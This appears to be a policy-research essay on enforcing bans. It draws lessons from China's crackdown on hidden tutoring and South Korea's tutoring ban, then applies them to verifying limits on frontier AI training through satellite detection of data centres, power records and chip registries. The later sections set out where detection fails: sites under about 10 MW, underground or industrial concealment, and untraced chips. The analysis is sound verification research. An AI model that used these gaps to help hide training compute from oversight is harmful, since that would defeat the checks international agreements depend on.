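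Places at good schools depend on how a child ranks against others, so tutoring is worth most to a family when other children go without it. This competition gives families with a tutor more reason to keep quiet. Many parents might prefer that everyone stopped, but none can check that the others have. The families with the most to gain from enforcement are those who cannot find or afford a tutor, and they are the least likely to know where the lessons take place.

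A mother of four in Guangzhou told Sixth Tone that she and other parents felt incapable of teaching their children and needed professional support. In a 2022 survey by the researcher Yu Hui, nearly 90% of parents said they would not give up tutoring in school subjects, according to Caixin Global's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024).

Prepaid fees were useful to officials because a parent who quarrels with a tutor over money may decide to report them. Tutors who charge by the lesson avoid most such quarrels, since a dissatisfied parent can stop coming without having to ask for a refund.

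### The plan to "prevent, locate, and punish"

On 13 December 2022 the ministry and eleven other departments published a guideline on hidden tutoring. They wanted a "basic mechanism to prevent, locate, and punish" offenders within six months and an end to the practice by June 2024. According to Sixth Tone, they acknowledged that the many forms of hidden tutoring, an inadequate system for tackling it and a lack of joint effort had undermined the policy. A ministry official called home tutors and "high-end housekeeping" a blind spot in regulation, according to Zou's *Mechanism targets lessons after school* (2022).

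The departments banned advertisements for live-in and one-to-one tutors and told housekeeping agencies not to offer any tutoring. They also promised rewards for evidence of serious violations. Offending businesses would go on a blacklist and the national credit platform, and officials would publicise cases at least every three months. Three provinces had already released mobile apps that let people photograph a suspected class and send the picture to the authorities.

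Under Guangdong province's plan for carrying out the guideline, residents would patrol the buildings they were responsible for, landlords would refuse to let rooms to unlicensed tutors, and inspectors would make unannounced visits by day and night. Recruitment sites had to reject advertisements containing phrases such as "family tutor". Local education offices would keep lists of the companies and individuals most likely to offend. The province also encouraged schoolteachers to volunteer as monitors in their spare time and told schools to find out which pupils were attending illegal classes.

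Officials looking for bitcoin mines could start from electricity and internet records, but apart from the checks on websites, nearly everything in Guangdong's tutoring plan depended on a person seeing a lesson and choosing to report it. The province involved 14 departments, which may have increased the number of people looking but did not make lessons easier to recognise.

Inspectors found few cases for a country with about 160 million pupils in the compulsory grades. Xinmin Evening News reports that the ministry counted somewhat more than 2,200 cases of hidden tutoring in the first year after the ban, and 1,042 instances of people illegally teaching one-to-one or in similar ways in a single winter holiday. These figures include only detected cases, so they are a lower limit on how much tutoring took place.

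Hidden tutoring was also hard to punish. The penalty rules that came into force in October 2023 are harshest on the businesses that are easiest to find. Anyone who runs an unlicensed tutoring institution must refund the fees and pay a fine of one to five times the illegal income. A business counts as an institution only if it has dedicated premises or a website or app, as well as at least two staff and a division of duties. Other hidden tutoring carries anything from a warning to a fine of 100,000 yuan.

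Under the deterrence formula in Parshall's analysis, a company that keeps its illegal income if it escapes, and pays five times as much if caught, is deterred once its risk of detection passes 17% (1 / (1 + 5)). A private tutor who expects to earn 200,000 yuan and risks a fine of 100,000 is deterred only above 67%. If losing their job would cost a serving schoolteacher 2 million yuan, the threshold falls to about 9%. The threat of punishment should therefore work far better on schoolteachers than on freelance tutors, even if inspectors find them equally rarely.

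Dong Shengzu, who sat on a national committee of experts on tutoring regulation, told Xinmin Evening News that unlicensed tutoring was more complex, secretive and flexible than the ordinary tutoring business. He advised local authorities to concentrate on companies that were evading the ban in an organised way, which was realistic but left most tutoring in private homes untouched.

Officials did not meet the June 2024 deadline. In January 2024 the ministry had to tell local governments to step up enforcement, and by 2026 people in the industry described looser enforcement. The Shanghai teacher said penalties for weekend classes had become rare "unless someone is specifically reported". A February 2026 case in Beijing's Shijingshan district began with reports from the public, which led officials to inspect the suspected premises, according to GMT8 Press' *Beijing's Shijingshan district reports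 a case of illegally conducting offline subject training* (2026).

### How a Beijing company became findable

In January 2026, regulators in Beijing's Haidian district announced a fine of 67.28 million yuan (9.7 million dollars) against Beijing Hanxiu Bowen Culture Consulting, the largest for unlicensed tutoring since the ban. The fine was 4.25 times the 15.83 million yuan the company had collected in fees. The whole sector had paid 15.35 million yuan in fines in the first eight months of 2021, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Slaps Record Fine on Illegal Tutoring Firm* (2026).

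Except for its licence, the company resembled the tutoring companies that had been visible before. It had a registered address in an office building and paid social insurance for 18 employees in 2024. Its pupils came to lessons in person, and it must have had many to earn that income. Dong had named "cultural consulting" as a common disguise two years earlier, so an official who compared company names with payrolls and tutoring complaints could have suspected it.

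Even so, the company taught for about 21 months, from October 2023 until inspectors first caught it on 15 July 2025. It kept teaching, and the district's education commission caught it again eight days later. A company with an office and a payroll lasted that long in one of the most closely watched districts in China, so routine inspections are unlikely to catch a tutor who has neither.

Splitting into individual tutors would have protected the business. Its income averaged about 750,000 yuan a month. At 100 yuan an hour, roughly 90 tutors working 20 hours a week would earn the same with no company, office or payroll. Inspectors would have to find them one by one, and each would face a fine of at most 100,000 yuan. Operating as a company carried more risk, but a brand and a regular classroom let it teach larger groups and attract families who did not already know a tutor.

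### Who carried on, and at what price

Researchers can detect hidden tutoring through household surveys because they ask families directly. The best evidence on the national trend comes from the China Institute for Educational Finance Research at Peking University, which surveyed families' education spending in 2017 and again in later years. Caixin Global reported in 2024 that Wei Yi, a researcher at the institute, had found that the share of pupils receiving academic tutoring outside school had fallen to 13.5% by 2023.

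Average household spending on academic tutoring also fell 39%, from 2,454 yuan in 2021 to 1,508 yuan in 2022, according to Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets, AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026). Covid lockdowns probably explain part of the drop. But the lockdowns had ended by 2023, and tutoring's share of household education budgets recovered only from 7.9% to 9%, still well below the 14.6% of 2021.

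These figures are strong evidence against calling the ban a failure. Many families had bought tutoring because it was advertised, nearby and affordable. When the local centre closed, they stopped and did not hire another tutor, so the state had no hidden tutoring to find among them.

Even so, a large trade survived. If the 13.5% rate held across the compulsory grades, more than 20 million children were still being tutored in school subjects in 2023, though some of them attended lawful non-profit centres. The survey may understate the total, since some parents will not admit to an illegal purchase.

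Wealthier families were the most likely to continue tutoring. In 2023 the top quarter of households by income spent six times as much on academic tutoring as the bottom quarter. Wei Yi found that high-income families kept their access to tutoring through expensive underground lessons. Although fewer pupils had tutoring, spending per pupil rose, especially in well-educated and high-income households.

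Liu and colleagues compared cities and reached a less favourable conclusion about the ban. Their online survey, begun in October 2023, drew 10,120 valid responses from mothers of schoolchildren, who recalled tutoring, spending and class rankings for each year since 2019. They measured enforcement by counting the official web pages and news articles in each city that mentioned undercover visits, blacklists, inspections, violations or public disclosures under the policy. They then sorted the cities into six groups by number of mentions and compared how families' behaviour had changed in each group.

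Tutoring rose more in the stricter cities. Participation was 2 to 6.6 percentage points higher there than in the cities with the least enforcement, and spending was 18% to 62% higher. One-to-one and similar individual tutoring accounted for most of the increase. The effect on participation grew with enforcement at first, then shrank to about 3 points in the strictest group, perhaps because tutors had become hard to find there. The poorest quarter of families did not increase their tutoring or spending.

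Liu and colleagues suggest that enforcement made parents anxious, so they hired individual tutors, whom officials find hard to monitor. This is plausible, but the index measures publicity about enforcement, and newspapers in a city with more illegal tutoring have more violations to report. More tutoring could therefore be partly a cause of the higher index. In the study's favour, a city's later enforcement did not predict its families' behaviour in 2020, before the ban. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a national household panel, the results were mostly in the same direction but were not statistically significant. That panel had only about 1,400 relevant children in 2022.

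The two studies conflict less than they seem. The comparison between cities removes any nationwide change, so it cannot show whether the ban reduced tutoring overall. Participation also rose over time among the families Liu and colleagues surveyed, but their main measure includes art and sports lessons, and the mothers in their sample were better educated than those in the national panel. Wei Yi's survey is better evidence of the national level of academic tutoring, while the study by Liu and colleagues is more useful for seeing where the remaining demand went.

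*The Rebirth of Shadow Education* (Ye and Ma, 2025), a smaller study in Xi'an, a city of about 13 million people, reports that the price of an hour of one-to-one tutoring for a junior high school pupil rose from 60 yuan before the ban to 100 yuan after it. Nationally, the average fee at the remaining licensed centres fell by 40% in the first year. The gap suggests that families were paying extra for individual attention, for the tutor's risk or for lessons at forbidden hours. The Ministry of Education and the China Consumers Association also complained in 2023 that hidden tutoring kept changing form, charged high fees and escaped supervision.

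Ye and Ma's figures should be read with caution. Their prices come from a sample of businesses in one district. They say in one place that they surveyed 300 teachers and 300 parents, and in another that 300 of 400 questionnaires were returned. The official statistics they cite list only 54 tutoring institutions in Xi'an before the policy and 36 after it, which cannot have been the whole trade in a city that size. Their main finding still matches Wei Yi's, since both surveys found that pupils spent less time in academic tutoring after the ban.

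### South Korea's ban and its paid informants

South Korea had tried a stricter ban four decades earlier. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power in 1980, almost immediately prohibited private lessons outside school. Chun wanted fairer access to education and lower costs for parents, and most of the population welcomed the measure, according to DW's *S. Korea struggles to clamp down on cram schools*. The government also tried to reduce demand by abolishing universities' own entrance exams, adding university places and broadcasting cheap lessons.

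Tutoring continued in secret. It became a black market that only the richest families could use, according to a summary of a talk by a scholar named Cho, published by Fisipol UGM, a faculty of Indonesia's Gadjah Mada University. The government later relaxed the ban, allowing pupils to attend academies in the holidays and university students to work as tutors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Private Education Thrives on Fear*. Some tutoring was still illegal in 1998, when the president of Seoul National University resigned after it emerged that his wife had arranged private lessons for their daughter, according to Cato Institute's *You'll Never Guess What South Korea Frowns Upon*. Two years later the Constitutional Court struck down the ban as a violation of people's right to educate their children.

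Similar kinds of people kept buying tutoring in Korea and China, even though Korea's ban came from a military government and lasted in some form for 20 years. Korea provides weaker evidence on how easily tutoring could be detected, because nobody measured the black market well enough to say what share of lessons the authorities found.

In 2009, when tutoring was legal again but subject to rules, South Korea began paying people to report violations. The main targets were cram schools that overcharged, stayed open after the local curfew or operated without registration. Some people made a business of reporting and became known as *hakparazzi*, from the Korean word for a cram school and "paparazzi". They could do this because a cram school has an address and a price list, and an informant with a camera could wait outside at closing time for the pupils to leave.

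This makes the scheme a poor test of whether money can uncover lessons in private homes. *Selective schooling and its relationship to private tutoring* (Exley, 2019) reports that South Korea still had some of the highest spending on private tutoring in the world a decade later. Most of that spending was lawful, however, so it is little help in judging how many violators the informants caught. Payment gives strangers a reason to look for traces visible from the street. For a lesson in a flat, the useful informants are the pupil's family, and a reward would have to be worth more to them than the lessons and the goodwill of the other parents. The rewards China promised in 2022 were for evidence of major misconduct, and a mathematics lesson for two children is unlikely to qualify.

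## How visible is a frontier training site?

Unlike tutoring, training a frontier model requires a building that draws as much electricity as a town and releases nearly all of it as heat. Researchers with no official powers have found and measured dozens of these buildings using public records and satellite images. Their methods work well for sites that draw more than about 10 MW but poorly for smaller ones.

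### The power needed for 10^26 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP lies within the range of limits in the draft agreements, so it makes a reasonable example. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they manage 40% of this, or about 396 trillion. The run then takes

10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

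A developer who wants to finish in 90 days (2,160 hours) needs about 32,500 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 to 1.7 kW, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site draws roughly 45 to 55 MW. That is about as much as 40,000 American homes use, and about 20,000 times the average load at a mining address in Jiangsu.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW on their own and about 150 MW with servers and network. As a check, scaling the larger figure down to 32,500 chips gives about 49 MW. Cooling adds to this, but data centres usually run well below full capacity.

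The site could be smaller under other assumptions. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 8,000 chips and 13 MW. According to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, most frontier runs probably use 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these twice as fast, which would halve the number of chips needed if the chips still ran at 40% of their maximum speed.

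The largest sites of late 2026 are far bigger than the example. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of their size. The last column shows how long each site would take to perform 10^26 FLOP if all its chips worked on the run as efficiently as those in the example.

| Site | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 3.6 days |
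| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 2.6 days |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 2.9 days |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 | 3.8 days |

Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to these power figures. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kW of equipment power per H100-equivalent, so a site with its mix of chips could match the example's 32,500 H100s with about 28 MW before cooling.

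Nobody could overlook a site like Colossus 2, but it could finish a forbidden training run in under three days between permitted jobs, and satellite images would not reveal it. Some developers also use well over 10^26 FLOP for training. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

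### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data centre with a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or another database. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images of Madison County for newly cleared land. They found large buildings there and compared them with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in an Ohio business park, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

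Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a factory or warehouse. Rows of cooling units with fans stand on the roof or around the walls, because AI chips produce too much heat for ordinary ventilation. Diesel generators stand in a line beside the building in case the main supply fails. A substation connects the site to the grid. A similar-sized building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

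Permits and company documents give details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American developer normally needs an air quality permit. The application may list the number and size of the generators, the number of buildings, the address and the owner. Companies also disclose a lot voluntarily. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, published the site's power capacity and number of chips in an annual impact report.

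To estimate how much computing a site can do, Epoch AI counts the cooling units. It has studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates

equipment power = capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lights and power supplies. Multiplying the result by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, gives the capacity of the whole site. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the team relies on cooling because it often has little other information about power (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

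At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to a capacity of about 212 MW.

Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of that figure. Epoch had adjusted its model to fit those same figures, so its errors will probably be larger at new sites. It expects four in five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. An enforcer who only needs to know whether a site is above 10 MW can tolerate a 40% error, but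 not one as large as the Wisconsin error.

Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025 and 46% on 3 December 2026, although the true figure for December could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. It says many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant total. Some large buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

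### Measuring a Chinese site from abroad

Outsiders can apply the same method to a country that gives them no access. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia where Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has data centres in three zones. The buildings look nearly identical, but those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of equipment.

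Satellite images also helped show which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had coloured ghost images around them. A satellite camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each. By August 2026, three of the four buildings had shown signs of operation. Epoch AI estimates that they had 170 MW of equipment and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the example run in 36 days.

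The site's computing capacity is much less certain than its identification. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, partly because outsiders could not see the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the models from Huawei's sales. They estimate about 2.1 kW of equipment power per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2. A country with less efficient chips therefore needs a larger and more visible site for the same training run.

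Huawei did not try to hide its Horinger site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records that land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and that a local government announced in September 2026 that the fourth building had completed its acceptance filing. The case shows how much an outsider can measure when the owner is open about a site, but a secret site would have no such ceremony or announcement.

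Collecting this information across a whole country also takes effort. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their company, SemiAnalysis, sells a database, compiled building by building, of more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a total capacity of over 24 GW. They report that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW facility in less than a year. An observer abroad would have to photograph each region several times a year to notice such a project well before it opened.

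### When images contradict the company

The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that has long studied nuclear sites using satellite images, compared two data centre companies' announcements with what was visible on the ground.

In October 2024, the builder Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said that work had begun. A free satellite image from the day before showed work under way. On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April showed that workers had not yet finished the foundations, and the frame was still only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped, from opening in the third quarter of 2025 to completing a first phase in December 2026, and the images fit the later date.

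Khazna exaggerated its progress, whereas the operator of a forbidden site would want to understate it. The Federation of American Scientists' second case, xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, is closer to that situation. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones. In July it obtained approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

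In Memphis, investigators counted visible objects and compared the count with a legal limit, and the company complied after the count became public. An inspector checking declared sites under an AI agreement could do the same with generators, substations or cooling units. But the Memphis investigators knew the address, and they could fly over the site, which a foreign enforcer often could not do.

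Estimating power from the images was less precise than counting turbines. A new substation looked about the same size as one that supplied 150 MW, which suggested that the site would get another 150 MW, and the local utility confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW.

The Federation of American Scientists considers images better for following known sites than for finding unknown ones. Its report covers data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, and the Federation doubts that an analyst could find even these without a lead, because their main buildings can look ordinary. Epoch AI's success is limited evidence that a state could find unknown sites, since most of its searches began with a tip. The example site, at 45 to 55 MW, would be among the smallest the Federation considered.

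### The limit at about 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten tried to find the size below which sites can no longer be detected. They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

A 10 MW data centre is visible mainly because of its cooling equipment. It normally uses large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building can be as small as about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a building this small looks out of place.

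Builders cool a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW, with air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same chillers, so even a perfect photograph would leave an enforcer with thousands of candidate sites. Steady electricity use wouldn't identify a training site either, because cold stores and telephone exchanges also have it.

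The best direct test comes from Joshua Clymer, who built a program in 2025 that classifies satellite images of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show how well the program would do in that range, and four cases are too few to show that it would always miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies, with better images and other sources, may do better.

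Searching a country for data centres is also harder than recognising one in a photograph. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, of which 20 are undeclared sites above 10 MW. A program that recognises all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would list about 1,020 candidates, and only one in 51 would be a real site. Inspectors could visit them all, but checking their electricity use first would help. If utility records ruled out 95% of the false alarms, about 70 buildings would remain. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining the two methods because a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual electricity bill.

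Heat images can help distinguish a data centre from an office, because chips that run constantly may keep the data centre within a narrow temperature range all day, while an office warms up and cools down. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this method as highly feasible and ready in less than a year, but says ordinary satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

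In December 2025, SatVu, a company that sells heat images taken from space, published an image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. The company said the image showed activity inside. The data centre's owner was a bitcoin mining company, so a hot, busy building could as easily be a mine as a training site. After China's ban on mining, an official there could still treat either as a reason to visit.

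### Sites underground, at sea or inside heavy industry

These methods assume that the owner has not seriously tried to hide the site. A government that wanted to break an agreement could build one underground, on the seabed or within a large industrial complex. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but say that nobody can completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The 32,500 chips in the example fall within that range. They also say that concealment has received little study, so hiding a site could be easier or harder than they think.

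The sea is the least likely of the three. Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling would be feasible under water, but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians on land can replace a failed part within hours, but today's underwater capsules stay sealed until somebody lifts them out. Existing projects are also tiny compared with a frontier training site. The first phase of a partly submerged data centre near Shanghai was drawing 2.3 MW in May 2026.

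Teague and colleagues conclude that only a wealthy state would attempt an underwater site, and only if secrecy mattered more to it than cost and time. Outsiders would be most likely to notice the site during construction and maintenance, because these require specialised shipyards and vessels. Once the site was running, its heat would usually be hard to detect from above.

They consider underground or disguised industrial sites more likely. Baker and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site with strong security. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments already have ways to detect underground construction. But the sensors that pick up vibrations from machinery have to be close to the site, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

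The builders may be a greater risk to secrecy than the machines. About 3,000 people from several organisations were working on the Abilene site in July 2025. Epoch AI argues that projects of this size are much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. The argument is convincing for a gigawatt site in an open country, but weaker for a 50 MW site, which would need far fewer workers, and weaker still where the state can choose those workers and punish anyone who talks.

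A foreign enforcer can therefore be fairly confident of finding the largest sites, but much less confident of finding one just big enough for the example run. A hidden site could contain at most roughly as many chips as are unaccounted for.

### What a government sees at home

A satellite image can show a site only after land clearing starts. The host government can learn about the site months or years earlier, because the developer has to ask other organisations for electricity, permission and equipment.

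A developer's request for electricity usually reveals the size of the project. Texas now has a special procedure for any new customer who wants 75 MW or more, and a draft rule published in March 2026 would require these customers to disclose more about their projects, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. By October 2025, large customers had asked to connect 205 GW of demand to the state's main grid, up from 56 GW a year earlier, and data centres accounted for 70% of the new total (Law360, *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects In Texas*, 2025). Henry's *Large Load Update* counts 80 projects that expect to use more than a gigawatt each.

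The Texas queue is about ten times the total capacity of the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide. Many of the requested projects will probably never be built, so an official could not treat each request as a future training site. But the list of applicants is short enough to check, and it includes large projects before they are built.

The example site might fall outside the Texas procedure, because its 49 MW of equipment would need a connection of about 59 to 68 MW, using Epoch AI's multipliers for overheads. But it would qualify for a federal registry. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a plan that requires utilities to report customers that use 50 MW or more, including in PJM, a grid that serves much of the eastern United States.

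Building permits also reach the home government first. Epoch AI can use only the permits that local authorities publish, and many authorities, particularly outside the United States, publish none. A government can order its own officials to hand over all of them. It can also ask suppliers for the names of customers who have bought large chillers, transformers or generators. Baker and colleagues note that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a site even if the owner had obtained the chips secretly. A foreign enforcer has to rely on suppliers' public statements or on documents that somebody passes on.

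American developers already hide many projects from the public. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, describes a landowner named Grosser who received an offer from a man representing an unnamed "Fortune 100 company". The man would not give his name and wanted Grosser to sign a non-disclosure agreement before he said any more. Meta has used a holding company called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Cleanview, a private data company, still found more than 500 projects despite the secrecy. A government could go further and require the holding company to name its owner.

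The United States still lacks a complete official list of its data centres. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of every data centre of 1 MW or more. The survey would begin in 2027 and have about 1,400 respondents. Satellite detection becomes unreliable below 10 MW, so the survey could cover many sites that outsiders would miss.

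A survey would miss a secret site because its owner would not answer. It could still help enforcers find the site if the law let them compare the answers with utility records. They would have reason to visit any large electricity customer that had not answered and had no obvious need for so much power.

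## Can the chips be followed when the building is not known?

The owner of a secret training site can keep its address off every official list but still needs thousands of chips, and very few companies can make them. A state could count the chips as they leave the factory and track each one to a building. That should work well for chips made after the counting begins. But nobody kept such records for the millions of chips already sold, and smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them past existing controls.

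### From silicon to server

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but leave the manufacturing to others. A factory, or fab, builds the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers, using lithography machines that print patterns with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A packaging plant then mounts each piece of silicon beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip running. Finally, a server maker installs the chips and sells the finished machines.

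Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies control the early steps. The table adds the records that each step should leave behind.

| Step | Who controls it | Records an auditor could use |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) only | Which fab received each machine |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), almost all | Wafers processed, working chips per wafer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks delivered to each packaging plant |
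| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival at similar scale | Finished chips and who received them |
| Server assembly | Many companies | Which chips went into which server, and the buyer |

Several of these records cover the same chips, so an auditor can check one against another. Suppose each chip uses six memory stacks, and memory makers deliver 6 million stacks to a packaging plant that reports 900,000 finished chips. Those chips account for 5.4 million stacks. The other 600,000 are enough for another 100,000 chips, so the plant would have to show that those stacks were faulty or in storage.

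A secret fab is not currently a realistic way to evade these checks. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret. Even if simpler chips became good enough, the fab would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

### What a registry would record

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, data centre operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where they keep them, and a sale requires an update. Scher and Thiergart think a government could set this up in less than a year. The registry could track new chips from the fab through testing, packaging and installation.

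Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the registered chips. If 1% of the chips at a large site were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300). An owner could still remove chips after the inspectors left, so Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras and perimeter controls. They also suggest moving chips into a few data centres so that there are fewer entrances to monitor.

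### How many chips have a known owner

The best public substitute for a registry is a set of estimates by Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten used them in mid-2026 to tally the world's frontier AI chips. Manufacturers had made 20.2 million, and Epoch AI had assigned 15.7 million of them (78%) to named companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to owners in China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Identified data centres held only about 15% of the total, or some 3 million.

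These figures probably measure H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which also implies about 20 million worldwide.

The word "traced" also overstates what Epoch AI has done, because it has not followed any individual chip. It starts with the revenue that chip companies report and divides it among buyers using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. Nvidia, for example, has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Many of its chips reach these customers through server makers, so even Nvidia's direct sales would not show who ended up with every chip.

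Errors in this kind of accounting can be large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April the group found it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had overstated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

The largest owners are easier to count. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government could question all five quickly. Most of the other owners are probably lawful too. They include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, national laboratories and businesses that prefer to run their own hardware.

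### Why an owner is not an address

An official who knows that Google owns 5 million H100-equivalents still does not know which buildings, or even which countries, they are in. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its ownership data leave out location and that American cloud companies often build abroad. The owner also may not be the user, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and Epoch AI counts them as belonging to the cloud companies. To find out who is training a model, an official would also need the cloud company's customer records.

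Newer data have narrowed the gap. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimates, based on customs records, suggest that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). Customs records don't show where chips go once they are inside a country. For individual buildings, the 15% in Koopmanschap and Barten's account dates from November 2025, and Epoch AI's coverage has since risen to 46%.

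The total also keeps growing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of the stock in the mid-year account.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

A hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving about a million untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

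The limit is too high to be much use on its own. A million H100-equivalents would fill about 30 sites like the earlier example, which used 32,500 H100s to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Together, those sites could finish the same run in about three days. To rule out one such site by accounting alone, a state would have to trace all but 0.16% of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI's mistake over Oracle was 30 times larger than that.

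The limit also assumes that chips with a known owner are not in a hidden building. A government that wanted to break an agreement could order one of its own companies to put some there, and the ownership figures would not change. Only an inspection of the owner's declared sites would reveal that chips were missing.

### The argument for tracking chips instead of buildings

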